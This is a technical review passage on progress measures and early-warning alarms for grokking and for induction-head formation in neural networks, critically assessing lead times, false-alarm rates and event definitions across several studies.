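*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "progress measure" for a number that depends on the state of training and predicts when training will succeed. The networks it studied learned sparse parities, where each input is a list of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of *k* of them. The network must learn which *k*. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three positions right correlates no better with the label than a guess with none right. In most of the networks tested, the error plateaued for a long time and then dropped quickly.

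Barak and colleagues prove that, for certain starting weights, the gradient averaged over all inputs is already larger for the *k* relevant positions than for the others. Training can therefore strengthen the right weights from the first step, long before the predictions improve. They use this to explain why none of a million training runs succeeded early, as some would have if training were a random search.

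This theory led them to track the largest change in any weight since the start of training,

ρ(*t*) = maxᵢ |*w*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(0)|.

The measure revealed gradual movement during the plateau. It also behaved differently in a network trained on noise, which served as a null model.

They also analysed a simplified network that shows how the score can stay flat while the weights change steadily. It divides the inputs into *k* groups with one relevant input in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. If *k* = 3 and every weight starts at 1, each relevant weight *v* grows at a rate of *v*², which gives *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), and the irrelevant weights stay at 1. With 1,000 inputs per group, *v* has doubled by *t* = 0.5, but the error rate is still 49.99%. It falls to 49% only at *t* = 0.91, and is below 1% by *t* = 0.99. Two early readings would be enough for a forecast here,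 because 1/*v* falls in a straight line to zero at *t* = 1, but we don't have such an equation for full-sized networks.

### Measures that need the finished model

Someone training a network on sparse parities could log ρ from the first step, since it doesn't depend on knowing which inputs matter. But to compute excluded loss at epoch 2,000, you need the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the final weights. The frequencies also change with the seed. One of the other runs used 40, 44 and 53, none of which the main run used.

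Choosing frequencies this way guarantees that the restricted loss ends low and the excluded loss ends high, because the finished network relies on those frequencies. Only the path between the start and the end is informative. That path had a similar shape in all five runs, so the three phases are unlikely to be a product of flexible analysis.

Nanda and colleagues mention a partial fix in a footnote, which is to compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and take the largest. They report that the curves look broadly similar. This version could run live on a new seed. By the earlier formula, searching over 56 signals adds only ln 56/*D* evaluations, or about 8 when *D* = 0.5. With a reading every 100 epochs, that is about 800 epochs out of a phase lasting 8,000.

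The fix still depends on knowing that the circuit is made of waves, which researchers learned by reverse-engineering a trained network. On a new task, nobody would know what to delete. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, so nearly all the evidence that internal signals can give early warning is retrospective.

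Even with the right frequencies, the signals don't predict when the transition will happen. All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times across runs. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict this timing. They also didn't set a threshold beforehand or count hits and false alarms on new runs, which some later work on grokking detectors does. The modular addition results are therefore strong evidence that a theory-derived metric can reveal progress thousands of steps before the score does, but they don't show how often an alarm based on that metric would be right.

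It is also unclear how much carries over to large models. Grokking requires a network to see a limited set of examples many times. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, although the network still learned individual digits abruptly. Language-model pretraining differs from the standard grokking set-up in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings transfer.

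### Simpler and more general measures

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, call Fourier-based measures overly complex and impractical. They propose the average distance between the network's internal vectors (embeddings) for consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/*p*) Σᵢ ‖φ(*i* + 1) − φ(*i*)‖,

where φ(*i*) is the vector for the number *i*, *p* is the modulus, and the count wraps round from *p* − 1 to 0. This needs no finished model. It does need the knowledge that the numbers have a circular order, which most tasks don't supply. Gu and colleagues count it as a strength that MED changes almost exactly as the test loss does. For an alarm this is a weakness, because a signal that moves with the test loss gives no warning of it.

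Their formal definition has the same gap. Any function of the model's parameters qualifies as a progress measure if some rule can map its value to 1 when the phenomenon occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Test accuracy meets that definition, and so would any other signal with no lead time.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) use measures that require class labels but no knowledge of how the network solves the task. They split a network into an encoder, which turns an input into a vector, and a readout, the final layer that turns the vector into an answer. Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which you can randomly project the vectors and still have an even chance of separating the classes with flat boundaries. A lower value means the vectors are better organized.

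They tracked critical dimension on modular addition, sparse parities and the composition of permutations, with three seeds per setting. It fell throughout training, not just when test accuracy jumped. Roughly 20% to 80% of the total drop came before grokking began when measured on training data, and 5% to 50% when measured on test data. This supports the idea of hidden progress on tasks where no one supplied the algorithm. However, these percentages can only be calculated afterwards, since they depend on the final value and on when the transition happened. A 5% change would also be hard to tell from ordinary drift.

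The readout, the network's final layer, gave a more distinctive signal. Chou and colleagues measured how well its learning signal lined up with the correct labels on training data and on test data. The difference between training and test alignment was large before grokking, peaked at about the time training accuracy reached 100%, and faded as the network generalized. It was much smaller in comparable runs without grokking. A large difference shows that the readout is fitting the training examples, but a network can do that without later generalizing.

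The same measures also showed that a known example of grokking on handwritten digits is misleading. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension was getting worse, and so was the accuracy of a fresh linear classifier fitted to the encoder's vectors. An alarm that relies on hidden progress before grokking would therefore have had nothing to detect. The recipe for this example enlarges the starting weights more than fourfold and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Its final accuracy was about 80%, on a task where a standard older method reaches nearly 98%. With ordinary training, both the delay in test accuracy and the decline in the measures disappeared.

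### A richer task with known parts

Another option is to apply the same task knowledge to a harder problem. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trains a two-layer transformer on a few variable assignments followed by an addition modulo 59, such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", so the model has to look up the variable and then add. The training data excludes about 30% of the number pairs, as well as certain variables in certain positions of the sum.

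Exoo and colleagues derived seven progress measures from the finished network, each for one part of the mechanism. One gives the adding part the correct two numbers directly and scores its output on all 3,481 pairs. Others check whether attention goes from the equals sign to the right places, or whether a simple classifier can read a variable's name from the vector of the number assigned to it.

The adding part formed first, within about 5,000 steps. By the end of this phase, the measure for reading variable names had reached about 80%. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply as the lookup circuit formed. Some sums with variables in unfamiliar positions still failed until steps 14,500 to 16,000. The measures showed that these failures came from one variable, b, which the network didn't look up properly when it came second in the sum.

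This is more useful than a single progress score because it shows which part is missing. Exoo and colleagues also predicted from previous studies of modular addition that the adding part would use waves, and found a near-perfect match. Someone could therefore have chosen a wave-based measure for this task before training began. The fault with b was harder to anticipate. In a second run with the same settings, the jumps came at different times and the variable that lagged was k, on the left of the sum, so an alarm tuned to b after the first run would have monitored the wrong variable.

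## Alarms for grokking: lead time against false alarms

Four papers from 2026 turn internal signals into alarms for grokking, mostly with signals that don't require knowing the algorithm the network learns.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) looks for sudden changes in how the network's answer probabilities evolve. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of two training updates matters. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how well the network separates inputs with different answers. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) compares several forecasters on 466 grokking runs, then applies the same methods to language models.

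| | Signal | Alarm fires at | Event | Negative runs | False alarm rate (runs) | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Misfit of a linear rule to answer probabilities | 10 times the run's baseline, two windows in a row | 99% test accuracy, once | 12 | 50% | Median 1,068 |
| Xu | Effect of swapping two updates | 10 times the baseline, and above 20 | 98%, three evaluations in a row | 6 without weight decay | Not measured | 200 to 112,000 |
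| Golwala | Separation of answer classes | 2.5 times the value at step 3,000 | 95%, once | None | Unknown | Mean 950 |
| Howe | Several features combined | Threshold fitted to allow at most 5% false alarms | A fixed accuracy level | At least 5 per split | 0% on blocked runs | Median 10,400 |

### Sudden changes in the answer probabilities

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability of the correct answer on the same 100 training examples. They reduced these 100 values to 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Quantiles keep information that an average loses, such as whether a few examples lag behind the rest.

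They then divided training into 500-step windows and used dynamic mode decomposition to fit a linear rule to each window. The rule predicts each short stretch of readings from the stretch before it. Applying the rule repeatedly from the start of the window reconstructs the whole window. The residual is the size of the reconstruction's error divided by the size of the readings.

With a single quantile, the readings −8, −4, −2 and −1 fit the rule "multiply by one half" exactly, so the residual is 0. If the last reading is −6 instead, the best multiplier is 0.62, the reconstruction is −8, −5.0, −3.1 and −1.9, and the residual is 0.40. A high residual means no simple linear rule describes how the probabilities changed in that window.

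The main alarm rule requires the residual to exceed ten times the run's own baseline for two windows in a row. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers as rules of thumb, without tuning them, and tested the rule on new seeds. Five of the test runs grokked and 12 didn't. They also report two rules that need only one window:

| Residual must exceed | Grokking runs caught in time | Other runs with an alarm | Median lead |
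|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 (1.00) | 11 of 12 (0.917) | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 (0.80) | 6 of 12 (0.50) | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 3 of 12 (0.25) | Not given |

The main rule raised four correct alarms and six false ones. With the same error rates and a base rate of 2%, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

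These results look much worse than the paper's headline figure, an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 0.93 means that 56 of the 5 × 12 = 60 pairs of runs are in the right order.

The numbers for the three rules can't all come from one ranking of the runs, although Wang and colleagues present the rules as different thresholds on one detector. The strictest rule fired on three non-grokking runs and failed to catch three grokking runs in time. In a single ranking, those counts would put at least nine pairs of runs in the wrong order and limit the AUROC to at most 0.85. The mismatch is probably due to timing, because the table counts an alarm after the event as a miss, while a high residual at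 that point can still improve a run's rank. An overseer needs the alarm before the event, so the table is the better guide.

The sample is also tiny. The 95% confidence intervals run from 28% to 99.5% for the share of grokking runs caught, and from 21% to 79% for the false alarm rate. The median lead is 1,068 steps, with an interval of 142 to 2,426, but this excludes the fifth grokking run, where the alarm came too late. Including that run lowers the median to 574 steps.

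More worryingly, the main rule raised no alarms on a second set of 16 seeds, although five of those runs grokked. If the rule caught 80% of grokking runs and fired on 50% of the others, and the runs were independent, it would raise no alarms in a set like this about once in six million tries. Something other than luck must differ between the two sets. Across both, the rule caught 4 of 10 grokking runs and fired on 6 of 23 others.

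The definition of a negative run is also debatable. The non-grokking runs had weaker weight decay or none, but some seeds without weight decay do generalize after more than 500,000 steps, so some of the false alarms may have been correct but extremely early. The comparison also excludes runs with strong weight decay, which generalized early, and the cutoff for excluding them was chosen after seeing when the runs generalized.

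The weight norm, the overall size of the weights, separated the two kinds of run better than the peak residual did, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.41 on a pool of 22 runs. This is probably because weight decay acts directly on the norm, so the norm mostly reflects a setting the developer already knows. The norm was no use for timing, however. Wang and colleagues set each signal's threshold to give a 50% false alarm rate on the second set of seeds, then tested it on new runs. The residual detected three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, and the weight norm detected none.

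The residual does seem to reflect a real difference in the network. Adding the same amount of noise to the weights reduced accuracy about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. But halving the learning rate when the alarm fired gave no reliable speedup and stopped one run in ten from grokking.

### Swapping two updates

Xu's signal, the commutator defect, compares two orders of the same pair of training steps. Starting from the current weights, take a step on batch A and then one on batch B. Then go back and take them in the other order. The defect is

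*D* = (distance between the two end points) / (length of step A × length of step B),

with both step lengths measured at the starting weights.

Suppose the network has a single weight, now at 0.5. Batch A pulls it towards 0, batch B pulls it towards 1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Training on A then B moves the weight to 0.505, while B then A moves it to 0.495. These end points are 0.01 apart, and each batch's step from 0.5 has length 0.05, so *D* = 0.01/(0.05 × 0.05) = 4. If each batch pulled equally hard everywhere, both orders would end at 0.5 and *D* would be 0. The defect therefore depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradients change as the weights move.

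The alarm fires when the median of several measurements is above 20 and also more than ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three readings. Xu introduced this rule for modular arithmetic in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) and then applied it unchanged to two new tasks, which is a fairer test than choosing a new threshold for each. In SCAN, the network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply nested each parenthesis is. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of 12 SCAN runs and did not fire in the twelfth. It also came before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked.

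The leads are long largely because the alarm fires so early. Its timing was little help in predicting when a network would grok. In three Dyck runs with the same learning rate, the alarm fired at step 200, and the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu took a reading every 100 steps, so the step-200 reading was one of the three that set the baseline. In two SCAN runs with another learning rate, the alarm fired at step 1,500 both times, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

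Xu also reports that lead time follows a power law, proportional to the grokking time raised to a power between 1.13 and 1.27. An exponent above 1 would mean that slower runs get proportionally more warning, but an alarm that always fires at the same step *c* would produce the same qualitative pattern. If the network groks at step *t*, that alarm's lead is *t* − *c*. The slope of this lead against *t* on a log-log plot is *t*/(*t* − *c*), which is always above 1.

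An alarm set to a fixed step would also have done well in the modular arithmetic study. The study's alarm preceded 90% test accuracy in all 12 grokking runs, by 1,117 steps on average, and Xu gives a *p*-value of about 0.0002 for this ordering. But grokking occurred at about step 2,700 on average. An alarm set to go off at step 1,000 in every run would have had a mean lead of about 1,700 steps and the same *p*-value. The *p*-value depends only on whether the alarm comes first in each run, so any sufficiently early alarm would get the same one.

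If the defect predicts grokking rather than simply rising with training time, it should not trigger the alarm on runs that never grok. In the modular arithmetic study, networks trained on two of the six operations never generalized, yet their defects still rose to 30–50 times the baseline, well past the alarm threshold of 10 times. The grokking runs reached more than 500 times the baseline, so a threshold of 100 would separate the groups perfectly in hindsight, but the curves overlap early in training. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary for grokking but not sufficient. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means that none of the controls grokked, which doesn't show whether the alarm fired on them.

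One reason the defect might rise in runs that never generalize is that gradients shrink when a network memorizes its training data. In the formula, the distance between the end points shrinks roughly in proportion to the gradients, while the product of the step lengths shrinks with their square. Unless curvature falls as much as the gradients, the defect will rise whether or not the network later generalizes. In the one-weight example, moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 makes batch A's gradient small, which raises *D* from 4 to 21 although the curvature is unchanged.

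### Separating the classes

Golwala's measure, the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), uses the vectors that the network produces just before its final layer. Each possible answer is a class, and the average vector for a class is its centre:

ILDR = (average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance from an example to its own class's centre).

The ratio is 1 when the centres are 2 units apart and each example lies 2 units from its centre. It rises to 16 if the centres move to 4 units apart and each example moves to 1 unit from its centre. Golwala computes the ratio on held-out examples, so memorizing the training set can't inflate it.

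The alarm fires when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose that multiple with a sweep on one separate seed and kept it fixed in the main experiments. On eight seeds of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm fired an average of 950 steps before test accuracy first passed 95%, with a range of 500 to 1,300. The weight norm crossed its own threshold an average of 450 steps after test accuracy passed 95%.

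Golwala tested no runs that failed to grok without intervention, so the false alarm rate is unknown. In two runs grokking did not follow the alarm, but Golwala had cut the learning rate tenfold in both when the alarm fired.

Generalization is also already visible during part of the lead time. In another experiment with five seeds, Golwala measured test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm and found 31% to 37% in three runs, 99% in one and 7% in the last. Guessing among 97 answers gives about 1%. Computing ILDR requires labelled held-out examples, which can also be used to compute test accuracy, so an alarm set at 10% accuracy, for example, might have given nearly as much warning.

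Because the baseline is set at step 3,000, Golwala's two runs with more training data also provide little evidence about the signal itself. The alarm's lead disappeared in these runs, which Golwala attributes to the classes separating and the network generalizing almost at once when data is plentiful. But the alarm could not have fired before the network grokked in either run. With 40% of the available pairs, the network grokked at step 3,000, before the alarm could fire. With 50%, it grokked at step 3,100, and the alarm fired at that same step, its first opportunity.

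Golwala's longest lead time, 14,800 steps, came from a single run on a harder task, composing permutations of five objects. In that run, the weight norm also signaled grokking 12,600 steps ahead, although on multiplication its signal had come after grokking.

### When has a network grokked?

All these lead times depend on the endpoint each study chose. Golwala measures to the first time test accuracy exceeds 95%, and Wang and colleagues measure to 99%. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu requires 98% at three evaluations in a row. In the modular arithmetic study, Xu used that criterion to decide whether a network had grokked but measured lead times to 90%.

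Xu gives results for six of the SCAN and Dyck runs under two definitions, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters. The alarm is identical in both columns:

| Run | Alarm at step | Lead to 95% accuracy, once | Lead to 98%, three times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 800 | 7,300 |
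| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

The stricter definition raises the mean Dyck lead from 800 steps to 4,733 and changes which Dyck seed seems to give the most warning.

The gap is even larger when accuracy is unstable. At the highest learning rate on Dyck, test accuracy crossed 98% more than 80 times per run. In one run, the alarm fired at step 900, when accuracy first reached 98%, but accuracy didn't stay there for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900. The alarm's lead is zero steps if measured to the first crossing and 11,000 if measured to the point where accuracy held.

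Requiring three evaluations avoids counting a brief spike, while a lower threshold is closer to when the skill first appears. Having more than one reasonable definition creates a forking-paths problem in the choice of event instead of the choice of signal, so the definition of the event has to be fixed in advance along with the alarm rule. A lead of 950 steps to 95% accuracy can't be compared directly with a lead of 1,068 steps to 99%.

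### When the recipe changes

Of the four studies, Howe's grokking study controls false alarms most strictly. It covers transformers trained on modular arithmetic and small networks trained on handwritten digits. Howe fits all thresholds on one set of runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms, then tests them on other runs and gives no credit for alarms raised after the event.

Howe also distinguishes two kinds of negative run in this data. Some runs ended too early and would probably have grokked later, so an alarm on them may be reasonable. In others, the network had learned a structure that blocked generalization, and these "structural" negatives are the real test of an alarm. Howe required at least five negative runs on each side of every split, because an earlier fit with only one had proved meaningless, but five is still very few for checking a 5% limit.

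On new seeds with the familiar training recipe, a forecaster that combined several features predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay before grokking, with no false alarms on structural negatives. In another test on new runs, with predictions recorded beforehand, the median lead was 18,000 steps. The weight norm alone also predicted grokking under this recipe.

Howe then fitted the forecasters on ordinary runs and tested them on digit-recognition runs with a changed recipe. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero, and the combined forecaster failed too. A content probe, which measures how much the network's representations reflect the task's structure, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning. However, it is prone to false alarms where some negative runs have developed similar structure.

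The companion paper, Howe (2026), *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, shows how a training recipe can break the link between weight norm and grokking. One of its changes to training on modular addition adds a loss term that pulls together the internal vectors of examples with the same answer. This raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, and 22 of 30 networks still grokked. Howe then forced ordinary training runs to match the norm of 15 such runs at every step, using the same seed and data. None of those 15 networks grokked within 50,000 steps. Because the two sets of runs had the same norms, monitoring the norm alone could not have distinguished them.

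A second companion paper, Howe (2026), *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, measures the change by holding the norm at different fixed values. Above the best value, each increase of 10 units made grokking take at least 31 times as long in ordinary training, but only 1.22 times as long with the extra loss term. After such an increase, a forecaster fitted to ordinary runs would therefore overestimate the total time to grok with the extra term by a factor of at least 25.

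These experiments help explain why the features that suppress false alarms are the ones that fail under a new training recipe. Suppose 20 ordinary runs all develop well-organized representations, but only the ten with weight norms below 60 grok. An alarm based on organization alone fires falsely on the other ten. Also requiring a norm below 60 removes every false alarm and keeps every correct one, so any fitting procedure that penalizes false alarms will add that condition. If networks trained with a new recipe then grok at norms above 100, the condition blocks every correct alarm.

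Organization is part of what the network has to achieve under either recipe, whereas the norm condition only describes the circumstances in which earlier networks achieved it. But organization alone doesn't show whether something else is holding the network back, which is why the fitted forecaster needed the norm. An alarm with a low false alarm rate on old runs can therefore miss grokking on new ones, and someone watching only the alarm can't tell that it has missed anything.

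Howe avoided the problem partly by using theory. Howe took a range of norms in which grokking is possible from the companion papers, rather than fitting the norm condition to the ordinary runs, and combined it with the content probe. Under the changed recipe, this alarm missed no events and had a median lead of 12,400 steps, 53% of the delay. However, the range came from experiments with the same families of interventions, so a recipe outside those families would be a harder test.

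Fitted thresholds didn't carry over between modular arithmetic and handwritten digits in either direction. No forecaster met the 5% limit on modular arithmetic, where some blocked networks had formed the full structure of the task. Those networks showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before grokking.

A probe based on spectral measures gave the longest warning in the study, 34,200 steps in the first validation, and needed neither labels nor a known mechanism. It then failed a confirmation test for which Howe had recorded the failure criteria in advance. The probe fired on new structural negatives, and a run-by-run check showed that it had mostly been detecting Howe's interventions rather than the approach of grokking. The interventions and grokking were so closely linked in the original data that the two explanations looked the same.

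## Forecasting induction heads from the circuit that precedes them

The grokking alarm that held up best when the training recipe changed used a rule based partly on a known mechanism. The other half of Howe's study tries this approach on an unusually well-understood ability of language models, copying a pattern from earlier in the text. Attention heads called induction heads do the copying, and they rely on a simpler head in an earlier layer. This simpler head is a precursor, an internal structure that forms before a capability because the capability depends on it.

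### How two heads copy a pattern

If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the model's probability that "Dursley" comes next. This works for any repeated pair of tokens, even in random text, so it doesn't depend on the pair being a common phrase.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains the mechanism. An attention head attends to earlier positions by comparing a vector from the current token (the query) with a vector at each earlier position (the key). For an induction head to find what followed "Mrs" last time, the key at "Dursley" must contain information about the token before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer provides this by copying information from each token to the next position. The induction head then matches the query from the new "Mrs" with the key at "Dursley", attends there and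 copies "Dursley" to the output.

A standard one-layer transformer can't do this, since it has no earlier layer to prepare the keys. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by blending each key with the one before it:

new *k*ⱼ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change improved abruptly at using context, as deeper models do, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual.

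In ordinary models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly within the first few billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the gap between the models' loss on the 50th token of a text and their lower loss on the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of this gap. For large models, the evidence is only correlational.

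The previous-token head doesn't by itself determine when an induction head forms. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label an image using two labelled examples in the context. When they made a first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token from the start of training, the loss still plateaued and then dropped, much as before. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token part, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the result. Adding image classes delayed the matching, and adding labels delayed the copying. A previous-token head therefore shows that one part is in place, but the time the other two take to develop can vary.

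### A forecast from the training settings

Some of the timing is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the context length in tokens, induction heads start to form at about step

e^13.26 × *B*^(−0.369) × *C*^(−0.616).

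Doubling the batch size makes this happen 23% sooner in training steps, and doubling the context length makes it happen 35% sooner. Model size had no detectable effect. In cross-validation, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance among models left out of the fit.

The Pythia models, an open family with many public checkpoints, were trained with batches of 1,024 sequences and a context of 2,048 tokens. For these settings, the formula predicts that induction heads form at about step 400, or 0.85 billion tokens. Howe found no induction head in these models at 1.07 billion tokens and a strong one at 2.1 billion, so the prediction is somewhat early, even though the formula was fitted partly to six Pythia models.

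The training text also has to reward copying. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with two numbers. Frequency is the share of positions where a token that appeared earlier comes up again. Reliability is how often such a token has the same successor as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four (A and E) have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5. Across 60 small models trained on generated text, the boundary for forming induction heads was roughly

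reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

At a frequency of 10%, the reliability has to be about 37%. At 50%, about 20% is enough.

This forecast requires no internal signals, but it predicts the same formation time for every seed. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds each, formation times within a setting had standard deviations of about 2% to 16%. An internal signal is worth monitoring if it can reduce that uncertainty or show that a run isn't going as the formula predicts.

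### Thirty runs with the same settings

To test this, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The training data was an artificial language in which the current token determines the probabilities for the next one, and some passages repeat. Howe varied the distance between repeats because in the first design the networks could copy from a fixed number of positions back without forming induction heads.

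The alarm fires when the strongest previous-token score among the first-layer heads reaches 0.10. The event it is meant to forecast is a copying advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated random sequences, at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means giving the correct token about 7.4 times the probability.

The alarm came before the event in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the event. The Spearman correlation between alarm and event times was 0.977, where 1 would mean the runs had the same order on both. Howe compared this with an alarm based on the training loss, using the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight. The loss alarm had the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it fired after the event. Correlation was the only comparison Howe had pre-registered, and by that measure the precursor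 did no better than the loss. The early, gradual improvement in copying did not predict when the event would happen (its correlation with the event time was −0.03).

With the settings fixed, the events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before each event, so adding this lead to the alarm time gives an interval 300 steps wide, about five-sixths narrower than the original range. An alarm at a fixed step could not have narrowed the range, although it would have done about as well as Xu's alarm on modular arithmetic.

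Howe set the interval by split-conformal calibration. This method measures the forecast errors on one set of runs and makes the interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of them, here 90%. With 15 calibration runs, the standard procedure uses the largest error. Howe then tested the interval on the other 15 runs and, after recording the rule in a public code repository, on new runs with different settings:

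| Test | What changed | Forecast for the event | Events in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Nothing | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | Same | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | New language | Same | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

These are good results, but the samples are small. Fifteen out of fifteen is consistent with a true coverage as low as 82%, and five out of five with one as low as 55%.

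### Why the lead had to become a proportion

The last test used a different rule because the fixed lead had failed. The gap between alarm and event grew 2.27-fold when Howe halved the learning rate, and 2.35-fold when Howe halved the batch size instead. Both gaps would be over 2,200 steps, so the fixed rule's interval would have ended more than 1,000 steps before the event.

The gap wasn't a fixed number of tokens either. If it had been, halving the batch size would have doubled it in steps, and halving the learning rate would have left it unchanged. Looking back at 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, with a range of 74% to 90%, so the event step is about 1.19 times the alarm step. This would make sense if lower learning rates and smaller batches mostly stretch each stage of training by a similar factor, though Howe regards the reason for the 84%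 as an open question. The first two blind tests probably succeeded with a fixed lead because their changes hardly affected the speed of training.

The proportional rule is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a forecast of steps 6,105 to 7,480, an interval of 1,375 steps. At the original settings, that is only slightly narrower than the full range of event times. The rule is more useful when the learning rate changes, which Aoyama and colleagues' formula doesn't account for. In the third blind test, the events came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, so a narrower interval might be possible, but five runs are too few to set one.

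### Negative runs made on purpose

Every ordinary run at these settings forms induction heads, so the false alarm rate can't be measured from those runs. Howe therefore created runs without induction heads by removing something that induction needs. Ten networks trained on the same language without repetition, so copying never helped them. Another five had only one layer, which makes standard induction heads impossible.

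There were no false alarms, but the ten runs without repetition were an easier test than Howe had expected. Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form in them anyway, but its score never exceeded 0.061, well below the threshold of 0.10. Without repetition, a network needs only the current token to predict the next one in this language, so the previous-token head had no use either.

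For a harder test, Howe built a second language in which the precursor forms even when the capability can't. The odds for the next token also depend on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not anything repeats. The precursor alarm fired falsely in all ten runs without repetition, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe had already proposed a fix, which was to raise an alarm only when the precursor and the gradual improvement in copying appeared at the same evaluation. This combined signal gave no false alarms on the ten blocked runs. On ten runs where induction could form, it ranked the event times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The improvement in copying wasn't reliable on its own, as it gave brief false alarms on 2 of 10 runs.

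The two signals probably have different roles in the two languages. In the trap language, the previous-token head forms early for reasons unrelated to induction, so the time at which both conditions hold likely depends mainly on the copying behaviour. In the first language, that behaviour had not helped predict timing. A team using the combined alarm on a new task wouldn't know in advance which signal would determine when it went off. Howe also discarded two earlier trap languages, one because the networks couldn't learn it and the other because it delayed induction beyond the end of the runs. The combined alarm has therefore worked on one kind of trap and could still fail on others.

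Howe calls the false alarm rate "certified" because the appropriate alarm for each language stayed silent on all 33 manufactured negatives. By the bound given earlier, zero in 33 is consistent with a rate of up to about 9%. That bound assumes the 33 runs are equally good tests, but in most of them the alarm could easily stay silent, because the network had only one layer or the precursor was of no use in the language. Only the ten trap runs test the alarm with the precursor present, and zero in ten is consistent with a rate of up to 26%. At that rate, if 2% of runs contained the event, only 7% of the alarms would be correct, even if the alarm caught every event.

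Supporting a limit of 5% would take 59 silent trap runs. Howe ran all the experiments on a single consumer graphics card, so 59 runs seem feasible for networks of this size.

### Public checkpoints, and an event definition that broke

Howe also looked for the precursor in models that other groups had trained. In five Pythia models, it was already well above threshold at 1.07 billion tokens, with a score of 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019. By the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93. The precursor also came first in two generations of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The first generation had the precursor at 8 billion tokens and passed the copying threshold by 12 billion. The second had it at 1 billion and passed the threshold by 21 billion, though the checkpoints are too sparse to tell how much of that gap is real.

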